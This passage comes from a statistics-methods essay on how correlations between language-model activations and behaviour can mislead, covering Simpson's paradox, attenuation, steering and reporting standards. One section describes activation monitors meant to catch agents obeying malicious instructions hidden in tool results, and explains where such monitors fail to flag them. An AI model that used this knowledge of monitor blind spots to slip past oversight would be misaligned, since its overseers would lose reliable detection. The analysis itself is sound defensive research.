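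They also tested an older measure that multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the products. The reversal disappeared with this measure, and Kendall's correlation within the four groups averaged −0.53. In the other set of networks, however, the average within groups was only 0.11, compared with −0.41 for alpha alone, so a measure can avoid the reversal and still be a poor guide to training settings.

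### A reversal caused by two learning rates

A few extreme conditions caused the next reversal. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 Transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to translate German into English. They varied the amount of training data, the network's width and depth, and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

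As predicted, measures like alpha were mostly lower for networks that translated better. Adding networks trained with unusually large learning rates of 1.5 and 2.0 reversed the overall trend, although the trends within groups kept their original direction. The added networks translated badly and lay far from the others, so they strongly influenced the fitted line.

Yang and colleagues advise against letting poorly trained networks bias the results in this way. That is reasonable if the researchers decide in advance which learning rates are normal, because deciding after seeing the reversal would let them choose the trend they prefer. Excluding these networks also narrows the claim, because a measure that works only for well-trained networks cannot be relied on to identify poorly trained ones.

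The main analysis avoided the problem by changing one setting at a time. For example, it compared networks with the same size and training data but different learning rates, calculated a rank correlation, and repeated this for every other combination of settings. This removes differences due to the other settings, but it works only if changing the remaining one makes the scores vary enough. Networks with four to eight layers had almost identical BLEU scores, so the correlations across depth were uninformative.

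One long-standing idea is that networks generalize better if they end training in a *flat* region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, than in a *sharp* one. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) warns that comparing sharpness across architectures or training settings can produce Simpson's paradox. Its experiments compare networks with the same starting weights, order of training data and settings, changing only the regularization (techniques meant to improve generalization). In these matched comparisons, regularization consistently made networks sharper, even though the overall trend under some training conditions could favour flatness.

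*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) instead calculates correlations separately for each architecture. It proposes a measure of how simple a network's learned function is and compares it with the gap between training and test accuracy. The experiment trained each of two architectures with 27 combinations of settings and averaged the results over three random seeds per combination. In ResNet18, the new measure correlated more strongly with the gap than sharpness did. Among networks trained with mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, sharpness correlated negatively with the gap, so the sharper networks generalized better.

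The architectures are analysed separately, so differences between them cannot produce these correlations, but the 27 combinations still differ in several settings at once. A few combinations with extreme values could account for a correlation, as the two learning rates did for the translation networks. The paper also reports the best correlation among several versions of each measure, which tends to make every measure look stronger than it would if one version had been chosen in advance.

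## How often do reported correlations come from group differences or extreme conditions?

Ogunade, Nadaf and others found pooled correlations that shrank or changed sign within groups, while Bhattarai and Alhanai found one that mostly held. Nobody knows which outcome is more common, because no published audit appears to have checked how many correlations in a sample of interpretability papers hold within conditions. The nearest evidence comes from audits of other practices in interpretability, and from neuroscience and psychology.

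### What audits of interpretability have counted

In the largest audit, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026, *Position*) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, all from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% included a study with users. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them (95% confidence interval about 70% to 96%). The reported findings don't cover correlations, but the same approach could find papers that contain them.

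Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined causal claims in ten papers. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its claim, and five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal evidence without stating those assumptions. A second audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but its two coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would be very unlikely to appear. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and don't present their counts as estimates for the whole field.

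Two other papers argue that the field has a problem but don't count how often it occurs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often describe associations as if they were causal effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found regions that "predicted" the emotions in photographs. It runs a similar analysis on a language model with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. The analysis deliberately did not correct for the number of correlations tested. According to the paper, a correction would probably remove these results.

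### Correlations between brains and behaviour

Neuroscience is a close precedent because its researchers also correlate many internal measurements with behavioural scores. Rousselet and Pernet (2012), in *Improving standards in brain-behavior correlation analyses*, drew examples from 55 articles in 16 journals. They obtained the data for two papers and read the points off published graphs for the rest. None of their examples of possible false correlations remained significant after a statistical method removed the outliers. In other examples, removing outliers revealed a correlation or made it stronger. Some datasets formed two separate clouds of points, and Rousselet and Pernet considered it inappropriate to calculate a correlation for these without evidence that some cases would fall in between.

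Rousselet and Pernet said that they had not surveyed the literature systematically, so the 55 articles don't provide a rate. Even so, they concluded that many journals "regularly publish weak, false, or hidden correlations". Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees replied in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* (2012) that this reasoning was circular, because Rousselet and Pernet had selected studies they already believed were misleading, and objected that the pair had neither identified all the studies nor explained how they chose them.

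The two sides also disagreed about individual correlations, so the rate an audit reports can depend on the test it uses. One of the questionable correlations, −0.38, came from an earlier study by Schwarzkopf and Rees. It was not significant under Rousselet and Pernet's method, which removes outliers and then calculates Spearman's correlation. It was significant under an alternative proposed by Schwarzkopf and colleagues, which identifies outliers differently. They added that the relation had also appeared with separate measures of behaviour. They were defending their own result, but their simulations also suggested that Rousselet and Pernet's method often missed real relations and produced too many false ones.

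*Do you do voodoo?* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that a critique of social neuroscience found a seriously biased method of analysis in 54% of the studies it examined. The bias came from circularity, which is a different fault from relying on group differences or extreme conditions. Researchers chose brain locations because they correlated with a trait, then reported the size of that correlation from the same data.

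Interpretability researchers risk the same bias if they test many layers and report the best layer's correlation on the prompts they used to choose it. If a study tests 30 independent measurements on 50 prompts and none is related to behaviour, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.32 in absolute value. The bias from choosing among 30 layers would be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

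### What researchers do with outliers

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors*, tested whether psychologists remove outliers to make weak results significant. They collected 2,667 significant results from 153 articles, 92 that reported removing outliers and 61 that reported removing nothing. If psychologists did this, p-values should be closer to 0.05 in the first group. The typical p-value was 0.002 in the first group and 0.003 in the second, which was not a significant difference. Reporting errors were also no more common in the articles that reported removing outliers.

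However, this comparison may be unreliable, because some researchers who reported no exclusions had probably left out data. In 41% of the articles that reported none, the sample size implied by a statistical test did not match the one the article gave. Bakker and Wicherts also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 38% admitted having decided whether to exclude data after seeing how doing so affected the results. Because that figure includes anyone who had ever done this, it is weak evidence of what share of results were affected.

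*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* simulates how removing a data point affects the rate of false positives. It draws a million samples of each size from a population whose true average is zero, so 5% of the tests are significant by chance. Removing the lowest value from each sample and testing again raises this share, noticeably in samples of 6 to 12. A correlation across eight condition averages is about as vulnerable if researchers drop the condition that fits worst.

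### From differences between people to changes within a person

The closest match to the question of pooled and within-condition correlations comes from Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They reanalysed six datasets in which people had reported their moods, or had their heartbeat recorded, many times. For each pair of measurements, they calculated the correlation across people at one time and the correlation over time within each person, then averaged each kind:

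| Pair of measurements | Across people | Within a person |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| Positive and negative mood (personality disorders) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Positive and negative mood (depression) | −0.26 | −0.33 |
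| Positive and negative mood (mindfulness trial) | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Positive and negative mood, low arousal (general public) | −0.66 | −0.46 |
| Positive and negative mood, high arousal (general public) | −0.43 | −0.39 |

The correlation across people mixes lasting differences between them with momentary changes within each person, so it resembles a pooled correlation more than a between-condition one. Fisher and colleagues judged that the two averages agreed for four pairs and disagreed for five. The heart-rate pair disagreed only because they also controlled for each person's earlier measurements, which weakened the within-person correlation to −0.18.

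The three largest gaps all come from a dataset that combined 43 people diagnosed with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people. These groups are likely to differ on every measurement in those three pairs, which raises the correlation across people. The heart-rate dataset also combined patients and healthy people, but the groups did not differ in heart rate or its variation, and the gap was small. This is what the formula for splitting a correlation would predict.

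One person's correlation can also be far from the within-person average. For depressed mood and loss of pleasure, the individual correlations averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so some people had almost no correlation and others had a very strong one. With about 130 measurements per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07.

Fisher and colleagues argue that group results apply to individuals only if the process is *ergodic*, meaning that it works the same way in everyone and is stable over time. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, reply that this is too strict, because group results can also apply to individuals once researchers account for the relevant differences between people, either statistically or by design. For example, assigning people to treatments at random balances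 these differences on average.

Many psychologists seem not to consider whether group results hold for individuals. Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, searched a year of articles in three leading journals for statements that applied group averages to individuals without checking. They found such statements in the "vast majority" of papers, most often in cognitive psychology. The study measured how researchers worded their conclusions, which may still be correct.

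### Which of these rates could apply to language models

A distant point raises Pearson's correlation by the same amount whether the data come from a brain or a neural network. But it is much harder to generalize from how often such points affect reported correlations in brain studies to how often they do in studies of neural networks.

The 38% who admitted flexible exclusions might be a rough guide to what researchers do under pressure to publish, but interpretability researchers can usually generate more prompts easily, so they have less need to argue over a few awkward cases. Mismatched sample sizes, found in 41% of articles, seem worth checking for in interpretability research too, because language models also produce unusable answers, as Walsh and Barkett's did. The 54% applies to a specific procedure in brain imaging, and it is unknown how often interpretability researchers choose a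 layer and report its correlation on the same data.

Five disagreements out of nine pairs is a poor estimate of the rate, even for psychology. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 81% if the pairs were an independent random sample, but several come from the same people. The rate could well be higher for language models, because researchers often choose prompts that differ as much as possible. Their data are then more like the combined sample of patients and healthy people than a survey of the general public.

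### Why published cases cannot give a rate

The fraction of checked language-model studies in which the correlation weakened within conditions may not be representative of all such studies. The checked studies include only those that reported a within-condition correlation or published enough data for someone else to calculate one.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 correlations come mostly from group differences, and that researchers check one in ten. They find that 30 correlations fail the check and 70 pass. A correlation that vanishes makes a more notable paper, and many researchers don't mention a check that changed nothing, so suppose that they publish 27 of the 30 failures but only 21 of the 70 passes. A reader would then count 27 failures in 48 published checks, or 56%, although the true rate is 30%.

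The bias could also lower the apparent rate. Authors whose own main result fails the check might leave it out. If they published 9 of the 30 failures and 63 of the 70 successes, the apparent rate would be 12.5%. Authors may also be more likely to check when a plot already looks suspicious, which would raise the apparent rate. Nobody can correct for these biases without knowing how often each one occurs.

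Using only papers with public data has a similar problem. Bakker and Wicherts describe earlier work in which 73% of the psychologists contacted did not share their data. The articles with shared data had fewer reporting errors and stronger evidence. If interpretability is similar, counting only papers with public data would underestimate how often reported correlations come from group differences or extreme conditions.

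### An audit that would measure it

An audit should start with a random sample of papers from 2025 and 2026 that correlate a quantity computed from a model's activations with a score for its behaviour. Searching for phrases such as "Simpson's paradox" would mostly find papers that report the problem. The sample should include preprints and company reports as well as conference papers. A language model could screen the candidates, as one did for Moshkovitz and colleagues, if people also checked a sample of the papers it rejected.

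Correlations within a paper are rarely independent, so the auditors should take one from each, using a rule they fix in advance, such as the first correlation in the abstract or, failing that, in the results. They would then record:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of conditions, and cases in each | With few cases, the within-condition correlation is imprecise |
| What counts as one case | Repeated answers or neighbouring layers may not be independent |
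| Pooled and within-condition correlations and slopes | Similar slopes suggest that only the range differs |
| Change when each condition is removed | A large change can reveal one extreme condition |
| Number of layers, directions and scores tried | The best of many tends to be too high |

Researchers can easily misjudge what counts as one case. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives the example of a study that runs each model 20 times and averages the results. Such a study has one case per model, however many answers the researchers collected.

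The auditors should use the conditions defined in each paper, because choosing new ones after seeing the data could produce almost any result. Two people should classify each paper independently. When Lin and Liu's coders judged how well 30 papers disclosed their assumptions, they agreed on only 57%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Classification errors also bias the final rate. If the auditors classified 88% of the papers in each group correctly, a true rate of 30% would appear as about 35%.

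They also need to define failure, perhaps as a within-condition correlation less than half the pooled one. In Sofroniew and colleagues' data on Claude, the "blissful" correlation would narrowly fail and the "hostile" one would pass. Results this close to the cut-off are a good reason to publish every paper's values alongside the overall rate. Correlations that depend on one extreme condition need a separate count, because a relation can hold within most conditions and still get much of its apparent strength from one of them.

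The number of papers needed to estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{3.84\times 0.3\times 0.7}{0.1^2}\approx 81$$

for a rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points. A margin of 5 points would require about 323 papers.

Missing data could matter far more than sampling error. Suppose the auditors draw 200 papers but can analyse only 80, and 24 of those fail. The failure rate is 30% among the 80, but it could be anywhere from 12% to 72% among all 200, depending on the other 120. Drawing 90 papers and obtaining data for almost all of them would be better.

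When authors don't share their data, auditors could read the points off published plots, as Rousselet and Pernet did. This would work best for plots that colour the points by condition. For open-weight models, auditors could rerun the experiment, which AI agents now make easier. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that an AI system reproduced 1,299 of 1,695 quantitative claims (77%) from 20 papers. Ordinary code compared the numbers, so the system could not pass by declaring success. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, used 16 recent papers as reproduction targets, including work on emotion. Outsiders cannot rerun experiments on the activations of closed models such as Claude, so an audit of those experiments would need the developers to publish values for every case, as Sofroniew and colleagues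 did for their 64 activities.

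## When is a correlation between conditions good evidence?

An audit like this would be too strict for some purposes if it failed every correlation that shrinks by more than half within conditions. Some uses only require a difference between conditions, and a within-condition correlation can be low even when the representation affects behaviour.

### Uses that need only a separation

If a company wants an alarm that goes off when an agent starts following a hacker's instructions, the projection only needs to separate those cases from ordinary ones.

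Pearson's correlation is a poor measure of how well an alarm based on a projection detects dangerous prompts, because the correlation depends on how common those prompts are. Suppose the projection is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation, and its mean is 3 standard deviations higher for dangerous prompts than for ordinary ones. The correlation between the projection and the label "dangerous" is 0.83 if half the prompts are dangerous, but 0.29 if 1% are. In both cases, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary prompts catches 91% of dangerous ones.

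AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, but it covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Suppose 94 of 100 ordinary prompts have a lower projection than every dangerous prompt, and the other 6 have a higher projection than all of them. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags at most 5 ordinary prompts catches no dangerous ones.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that used an agent's activations to predict whether it would follow malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions in at least one of ten attempts. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive because it had fewer than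 the required 40 dangerous cases. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% threshold.

The error rates at a chosen threshold are therefore the right measure for an alarm. They should be calculated per unit the company acts on, such as a whole task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each attempt, and a task involves ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is about 40%.

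If we set the threshold at the highest projection among $n$ independent ordinary cases, we also need at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is 5% or less. The true rate exceeds 5% only if all $n$ cases fall in the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has probability $0.95^n$. This probability first drops below 5% at $n=59$.

The ordinary cases should also include conditions that the researchers did not use to build the direction or set the threshold. Devbunova's probe would have raised false alarms for most ordinary requests in a benchmark format. Changes to the model can cause similar problems. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that harmless updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while AUROC changed little. For example, if an update raises every projection by half a standard deviation, the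 ranking stays the same but a 5% false-alarm rate rises to about 13%.

A correlation between conditions can also be used to predict the average behaviour in a new condition, even if there is no relation within conditions. The correlation of 0.96 between category averages is more relevant to predicting how much Claude likes a new category of activity than the correlation of 0.35 within categories. But the sample size for that estimate is eight categories, not 64 activities, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.99. Predicting each category's average using the other seven would test this directly.

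### When the prompt acts through the representation

Whether to control for condition depends on how the prompt, the representation and the behaviour affect one another. We can draw each as a box, with arrows from causes to effects.

A prompt may affect behaviour by changing a representation, which is then called a *mediator*. For example, an instruction to play a ruthless character might activate a representation of ruthlessness, which makes the model more likely to help with fraud. In this case, the difference between conditions is the effect being studied, so removing it would remove most of the evidence.

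A prompt can also affect the representation and the behaviour separately, with neither affecting the other. For example, a multiple-choice format might raise an "evaluation" projection and separately make the answer shorter. The condition is then a *confounder*, a common cause of both. A prompt can also affect behaviour both through the representation and in other ways.

| Effect of the prompt on behaviour | Correlation between conditions | Slope within conditions | Effect of changing only the representation |
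|---|---|---|---|
| Through the representation | High | Same as between conditions | Yes |
| Separate from the representation | High | Zero | None |
| Both | Usually high | Differs from the slope between conditions | Yes |

The table assumes straight-line relations, accurate measurements, no other common causes, and a representation that varies within each condition. If the prompt determines the representation almost completely, subtracting the condition averages leaves almost nothing to analyse. The within-condition correlation could then be close to zero even if the prompt's whole effect ran through the representation. If the representation does vary, the correlation is still lower within conditions because the range is narrower, but the slope remains correct. A precisely estimated slope near zero within conditions is therefore better evidence against a graded relation than a low correlation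 is.

A researcher who wants to know the prompt's total effect on behaviour should not control for the projection, because that removes the part of the effect that runs through it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mistake can bias the estimate in either direction. In its simulated example, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. It lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it more in other ways. Controlling for smoking removed the protective part, so the estimated increase rose to 13 points. If the whole effect had run through smoking, the controlled estimate would have been zero.

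The effect of the projection on behaviour is a separate question, and estimating it does require controlling for the condition if the prompt also affects behaviour in other ways. No single set of controls works for estimating both effects. In this situation, *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhoea in Kenya, recommends a separate regression for each effect.

Over-control is a fair concern about Walsh and Barkett's regression on wagers, because they controlled for whether an outcome was paper or realized, which is the difference their direction is meant to represent. But over-control is unlikely to explain their result, because changes in projection varied widely between matched pairs and barely correlated with changes in wager.

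Researchers choose which prompts the model receives, so experiments on models have an advantage over Robinson's census data. If two prompts differ only in one sentence, that sentence caused any average difference in projection or behaviour. The experiment still doesn't show that the change in projection caused the change in behaviour.

Lu and colleagues found that the meaning of a user's message, as measured by a text-embedding model, explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the model's next response onto the assistant direction. This supports an arrow from the prompt to the representation. The "angel" and "demon" roles had similar projections but different rates of harm, which suggests that the role also affects behaviour other than through the projection. Controlling for the role would address this, but it would also remove most of the variation in projection that the study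 was designed to create.

### When noise hides a relation within conditions

A low within-condition correlation can also come from noisy measurements. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between cases. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variance is real and 30% is measurement error. Random error increases the variance of each score but, on average, adds nothing to their covariance, so it lowers the correlation:

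$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_x\,\text{rel}_y}$$

Here $\text{rel}_x$ and $\text{rel}_y$ are the reliabilities of the projection and the behaviour score. If the true correlation is 0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.60 × √0.20, or 0.27. Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*.

Attenuation is usually worse within conditions because a score's reliability depends on how much the cases differ. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 1. If the true scores have a variance of 9 across the whole dataset, the reliability is 9/10, or 0.9. If they have a variance of only 1 within one condition, the reliability there is 1/2, or 0.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticises a published study for treating reliability as a measure of a judge's ability when reliability depends partly on the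 samples scored.

Psychologists face a version of this problem with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. Nearly everyone is slower when the word names a different colour. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) showed that tasks with such robust effects often measure differences between people unreliably. An effect that is similar in everyone is easy to detect, but it leaves little variation between people. Similarly, if every prompt in a condition produces nearly the same internal state, the conditions will be easy to separate, but it will be hard to study how the state relates to behaviour within each condition.

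However, low reliability doesn't prove that noise is hiding a strong relation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* lists twelve published correlations between the Stroop task and a similar one, ranging from −0.05 to 0.23. Noise could have hidden a real relation, or the two tasks may measure different abilities.

The formula can show how much noise would be needed to hide a larger correlation. In Walsh and Barkett's matched pairs, changes in projection and wager correlated at 0.072. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.4, the estimated true correlation would be only 0.16, although the upper end of the confidence interval would rise from 0.18 to 0.40. For the true correlation to be 0.60, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.12.

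### Estimating reliability

Researchers usually estimate reliability by repeating measurements. If a judge scores the same response several times, the variation among those scores shows how noisy the judge is. If the model also answers the same prompt several times, the variation includes the randomness in its answers. The *intraclass correlation*, which compares this variation with the differences between prompts, equals the reliability of a single score.

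The noise in language models' judgments can be large. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same material three times and measured how well each model's judgments agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On one benchmark, agreement was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1.

Averaging repeated scores helps. If one score has a reliability of $\text{rel}$, the average of $k$ scores has a reliability of

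$$\text{rel}_k=\frac{k\,\text{rel}}{1+(k-1)\,\text{rel}}$$

In the earlier example, averaging five behaviour scores for each prompt would raise their reliability from 0.4 to 0.77 and the observed correlation from 0.27 to 0.37. Averaging twenty would raise the correlation only to 0.41, because noise in the projection would still lower it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used 50 repeated judgements per question, also found little benefit from using more than about 20.

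Researchers can test the reliability of a projection by rewording each prompt or by building the direction from different contrasting prompts. Running the same text again would make the projection look perfectly reliable, because the model computes the same value each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. The choice of what to vary matters, since Noël's directions depended much more on the wording of the prompts than on the task items.

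Repetition also can't detect a consistent bias. An LLM judge that always prefers longer answers may give almost identical scores each time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with high agreement could still produce many false positives, and recommended correcting their scores with a sample of human judgements.

Floors and ceilings in the scores also hide real differences among responses. If a fraction $q$ of cases share the lowest score, Spearman's correlation can't exceed about $\sqrt{1-q^3}$, even if the projection puts all the other cases in the correct order. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, at least 93.9% of responses got a 0, so the correlation couldn't exceed about 0.41. The observed values, all below 0.19, are still weak, but less so than they first appear.

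Judging the same response again doesn't help much with a floor, because the judge will usually give it another 0, but sampling more responses to each prompt can help. If one prompt produces a behaviour 1% of the time and another 5% of the time, single responses will usually look the same, but several hundred responses to each prompt will show the difference.

### What steering adds

Changing a representation directly can show that it causes behaviour, which a correlation cannot do even with averaging or better controls. If the prompt affects the representation and the behaviour separately, steering the representation should not change the behaviour. A steering effect that is specific to the direction is therefore evidence that the representation affects the behaviour.

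However, a large push may have a different effect from natural variation in the projection. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a component of Gemma 2 2B's activations that tends to be more active when the model reads the name of something it knows little about. Strong steering with this component raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they changed the component only at the name, setting it to a high value from its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), while setting it to the much higher value reached by the strong steering raised it by 12.0 points.

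Shih, Winnicki and Darve measured this gap for function vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They compared prompts containing correct examples of a task, such as translation into Spanish, with prompts whose answers they had shuffled. In Qwen, the effective steering vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. As a reference, they copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled prompt at the steered layer and every later layer. The full-length vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but these fell to 0.7% and 1.7% when the vectors were shortened to the natural length.

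The large push may still have worked in the same way as a push of natural size. If the effect were proportional to the length of the push, the predicted effect in Qwen would be 54% divided by 77, or 0.7%, which matches the observed result. The prediction for Llama would be 3.2%, somewhat above the observed 1.7%. The representation could therefore have a real but very small effect at natural sizes.

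Copying the natural activation at only one layer also had almost no effect, so the model probably relied on information at other layers or tokens too. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose both because steering worked well there.

Comparing slopes also helps. In Claude, steering with "blissful" raised Elo by roughly 5 points for each 0.01 change in the cosine, compared with 360 points across the 64 activities. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength and the published projections are cosines, this direction alone accounts for very little of the natural differences in preference. But the effect might level off at high strengths, and natural differences involve many directions at once.

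Steering can also be too strong to extrapolate from, because increasing its strength can first strengthen an effect and then weaken it, as Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) show in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*.

### Changing the representation by a natural amount

A better test is to copy the natural value from one condition into the other and measure how much of the difference in behaviour follows. Che and Li call this *installation* when the value comes from the condition that shows the behaviour, and *removal* when it comes from the ordinary condition. For the component in Gemma, installation produced 12% of the natural difference in behaviour between known and unknown names, and removal eliminated 7%. Neither effect was significantly different from zero.

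Huang and Liu (2026) found an even larger contrast in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. When they asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 40, setting one neuron to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77%. But copying that neuron's natural values between prompts with different instructions moved the model's choices only about 1% of the way towards those for the other prompt. Some individual swaps had substantial effects, but these went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the average.

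Other representations do have strong effects at natural values. As a check on their method, Che and Li set a refusal direction to its average value for refused prompts, which raised refusals by 29 percentage points. In a very small model, 147 components for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects accounted for about 95% of the natural difference, both when they were installed and when they were removed. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), copying selected components between generous and selfish conditions strongly changed how much money a model gave away.

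Installing a direction and removing it can give conflicting evidence about its role. Installing a direction for unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B produced 89% of the natural difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other parts of the model may carry the same information, which would make the direction sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. A researcher who tried only removal might wrongly conclude that the direction had no role.

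Lu and colleagues used a less extreme intervention than ordinary steering. Whenever the projection onto their assistant direction fell below the 25th percentile for a large set of responses, they raised it to that level. This reduced harmful responses to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores. The result is good evidence that low projections contribute to harmful responses, although the intervention changed several layers at once. It doesn't show that small differences above the threshold matter.

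A direction can be useful for detection even if steering with it fails. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared several directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, adjusting each push to have the same side effect on unrelated text. For both concepts in all three models, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best steered the model towards it. A company could reasonably use one direction for an alarm and another to change the model's behaviour.

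## What should a study report?

Readers can calculate within-category correlations for Claude only because Anthropic's researchers published an Elo score and two projections for every activity. Where a full table isn't practical, readers can get most of what they need from a few extra numbers, which researchers can usually calculate from data they already have.

### Choosing the conditions

If a study tests only two opposed conditions, no analysis can show whether behaviour changes steadily between them. The design should therefore include intermediate conditions. Researchers can create these by varying the strength of an instruction, from "slightly bored" to "extremely bored", or by varying a number in the prompt, as in the experiment with Tylenol doses.

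Projections take little compute, so researchers can also write more prompts than they need and keep a set that covers the range evenly. They should choose the set before they score any behaviour, so the choice doesn't bias the slope.

Each condition also needs several prompts, because a single prompt leaves nothing to compare within the condition. Eight conditions of 25 prompts give about an 80% chance of detecting a within-condition correlation of 0.20 at the 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, a study would need about 800 prompts in total.

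Researchers should leave some of the conditions out when they build the direction. They could build it from two conditions and test it on six others, which are less likely to share the incidental differences in format or length between the first two.

### Plotting the cases

A scatter plot should show each condition in its own colour, ideally with its own fitted line, because a single line through all the points shows only the pooled relation. With more than about eight conditions, colours become hard to tell apart, so a small panel for each condition works better.

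The caption should state the number of conditions beside the number of cases, as in "200 prompts in 10 conditions". MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, explain why this matters. Cases from the same condition tend to resemble one another, so they say less about the pooled slope than the same number of independent cases would. If each condition has $M$ cases, the usual formula understates the variance of the slope by a factor of

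$$1+(M-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the cases in a condition are. It is roughly the intraclass correlation of the projection times that of the residuals. If those two correlations are 0.6 and 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.12, and with 20 prompts per condition the factor is 3.28. The standard error is then 1.8 times too small, and the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 61 independent ones.

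### The numbers to give

A study should report the pooled, between-condition and within-condition correlations, with the slope for each. The three correlations can differ greatly. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, reanalysed a visual search experiment in which 11 people each completed four blocks of trials. Reaction time and accuracy correlated at 0.38 across all 44 blocks, 0.59 across the 11 people's averages and −0.41 within people. Only the pooled and within-person correlations, which had opposite signs, were significant.

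A study should report η², the share of variance that lies between conditions, for both variables, because differences between conditions can contribute a lot to the pooled correlation only if both shares are large. η² tends to be higher by chance when each condition has few cases. If $N$ cases fall into $G$ conditions that don't really differ, its expected value is $(G-1)/(N-1)$. That is 0.11 for 64 activities in eight categories but about 0.5 for matched pairs, so an η² of 0.5 is little evidence that the conditions differ when each has only two cases.

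Researchers should also recalculate the pooled correlation with each condition left out in turn and report the range. When Ogunade left out one language at a time, the within-language correlation of −0.127 between effective rank and the benefit of a larger model stayed between −0.138 and −0.117, so no single language was responsible for it. A whole condition can have leverage, just as a single case can, and *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that standard errors become unreliable when a few groups have much more leverage than the rest.

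The same recalculations provide a standard error that reflects differences between conditions, known as a *jackknife* standard error:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g\left(b_{(g)}-b\right)^2}$$

Here $b$ is the pooled slope and $b_{(g)}$ is the slope without condition $g$. For the twelve invented cases, the pooled slope is 0.95 and the usual standard error is 0.10. Leaving out A, B and C in turn gives slopes of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.20, and so a jackknife standard error of 0.61. The jackknife figure is itself very rough because there are only three conditions.

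### Repeated-measures correlation

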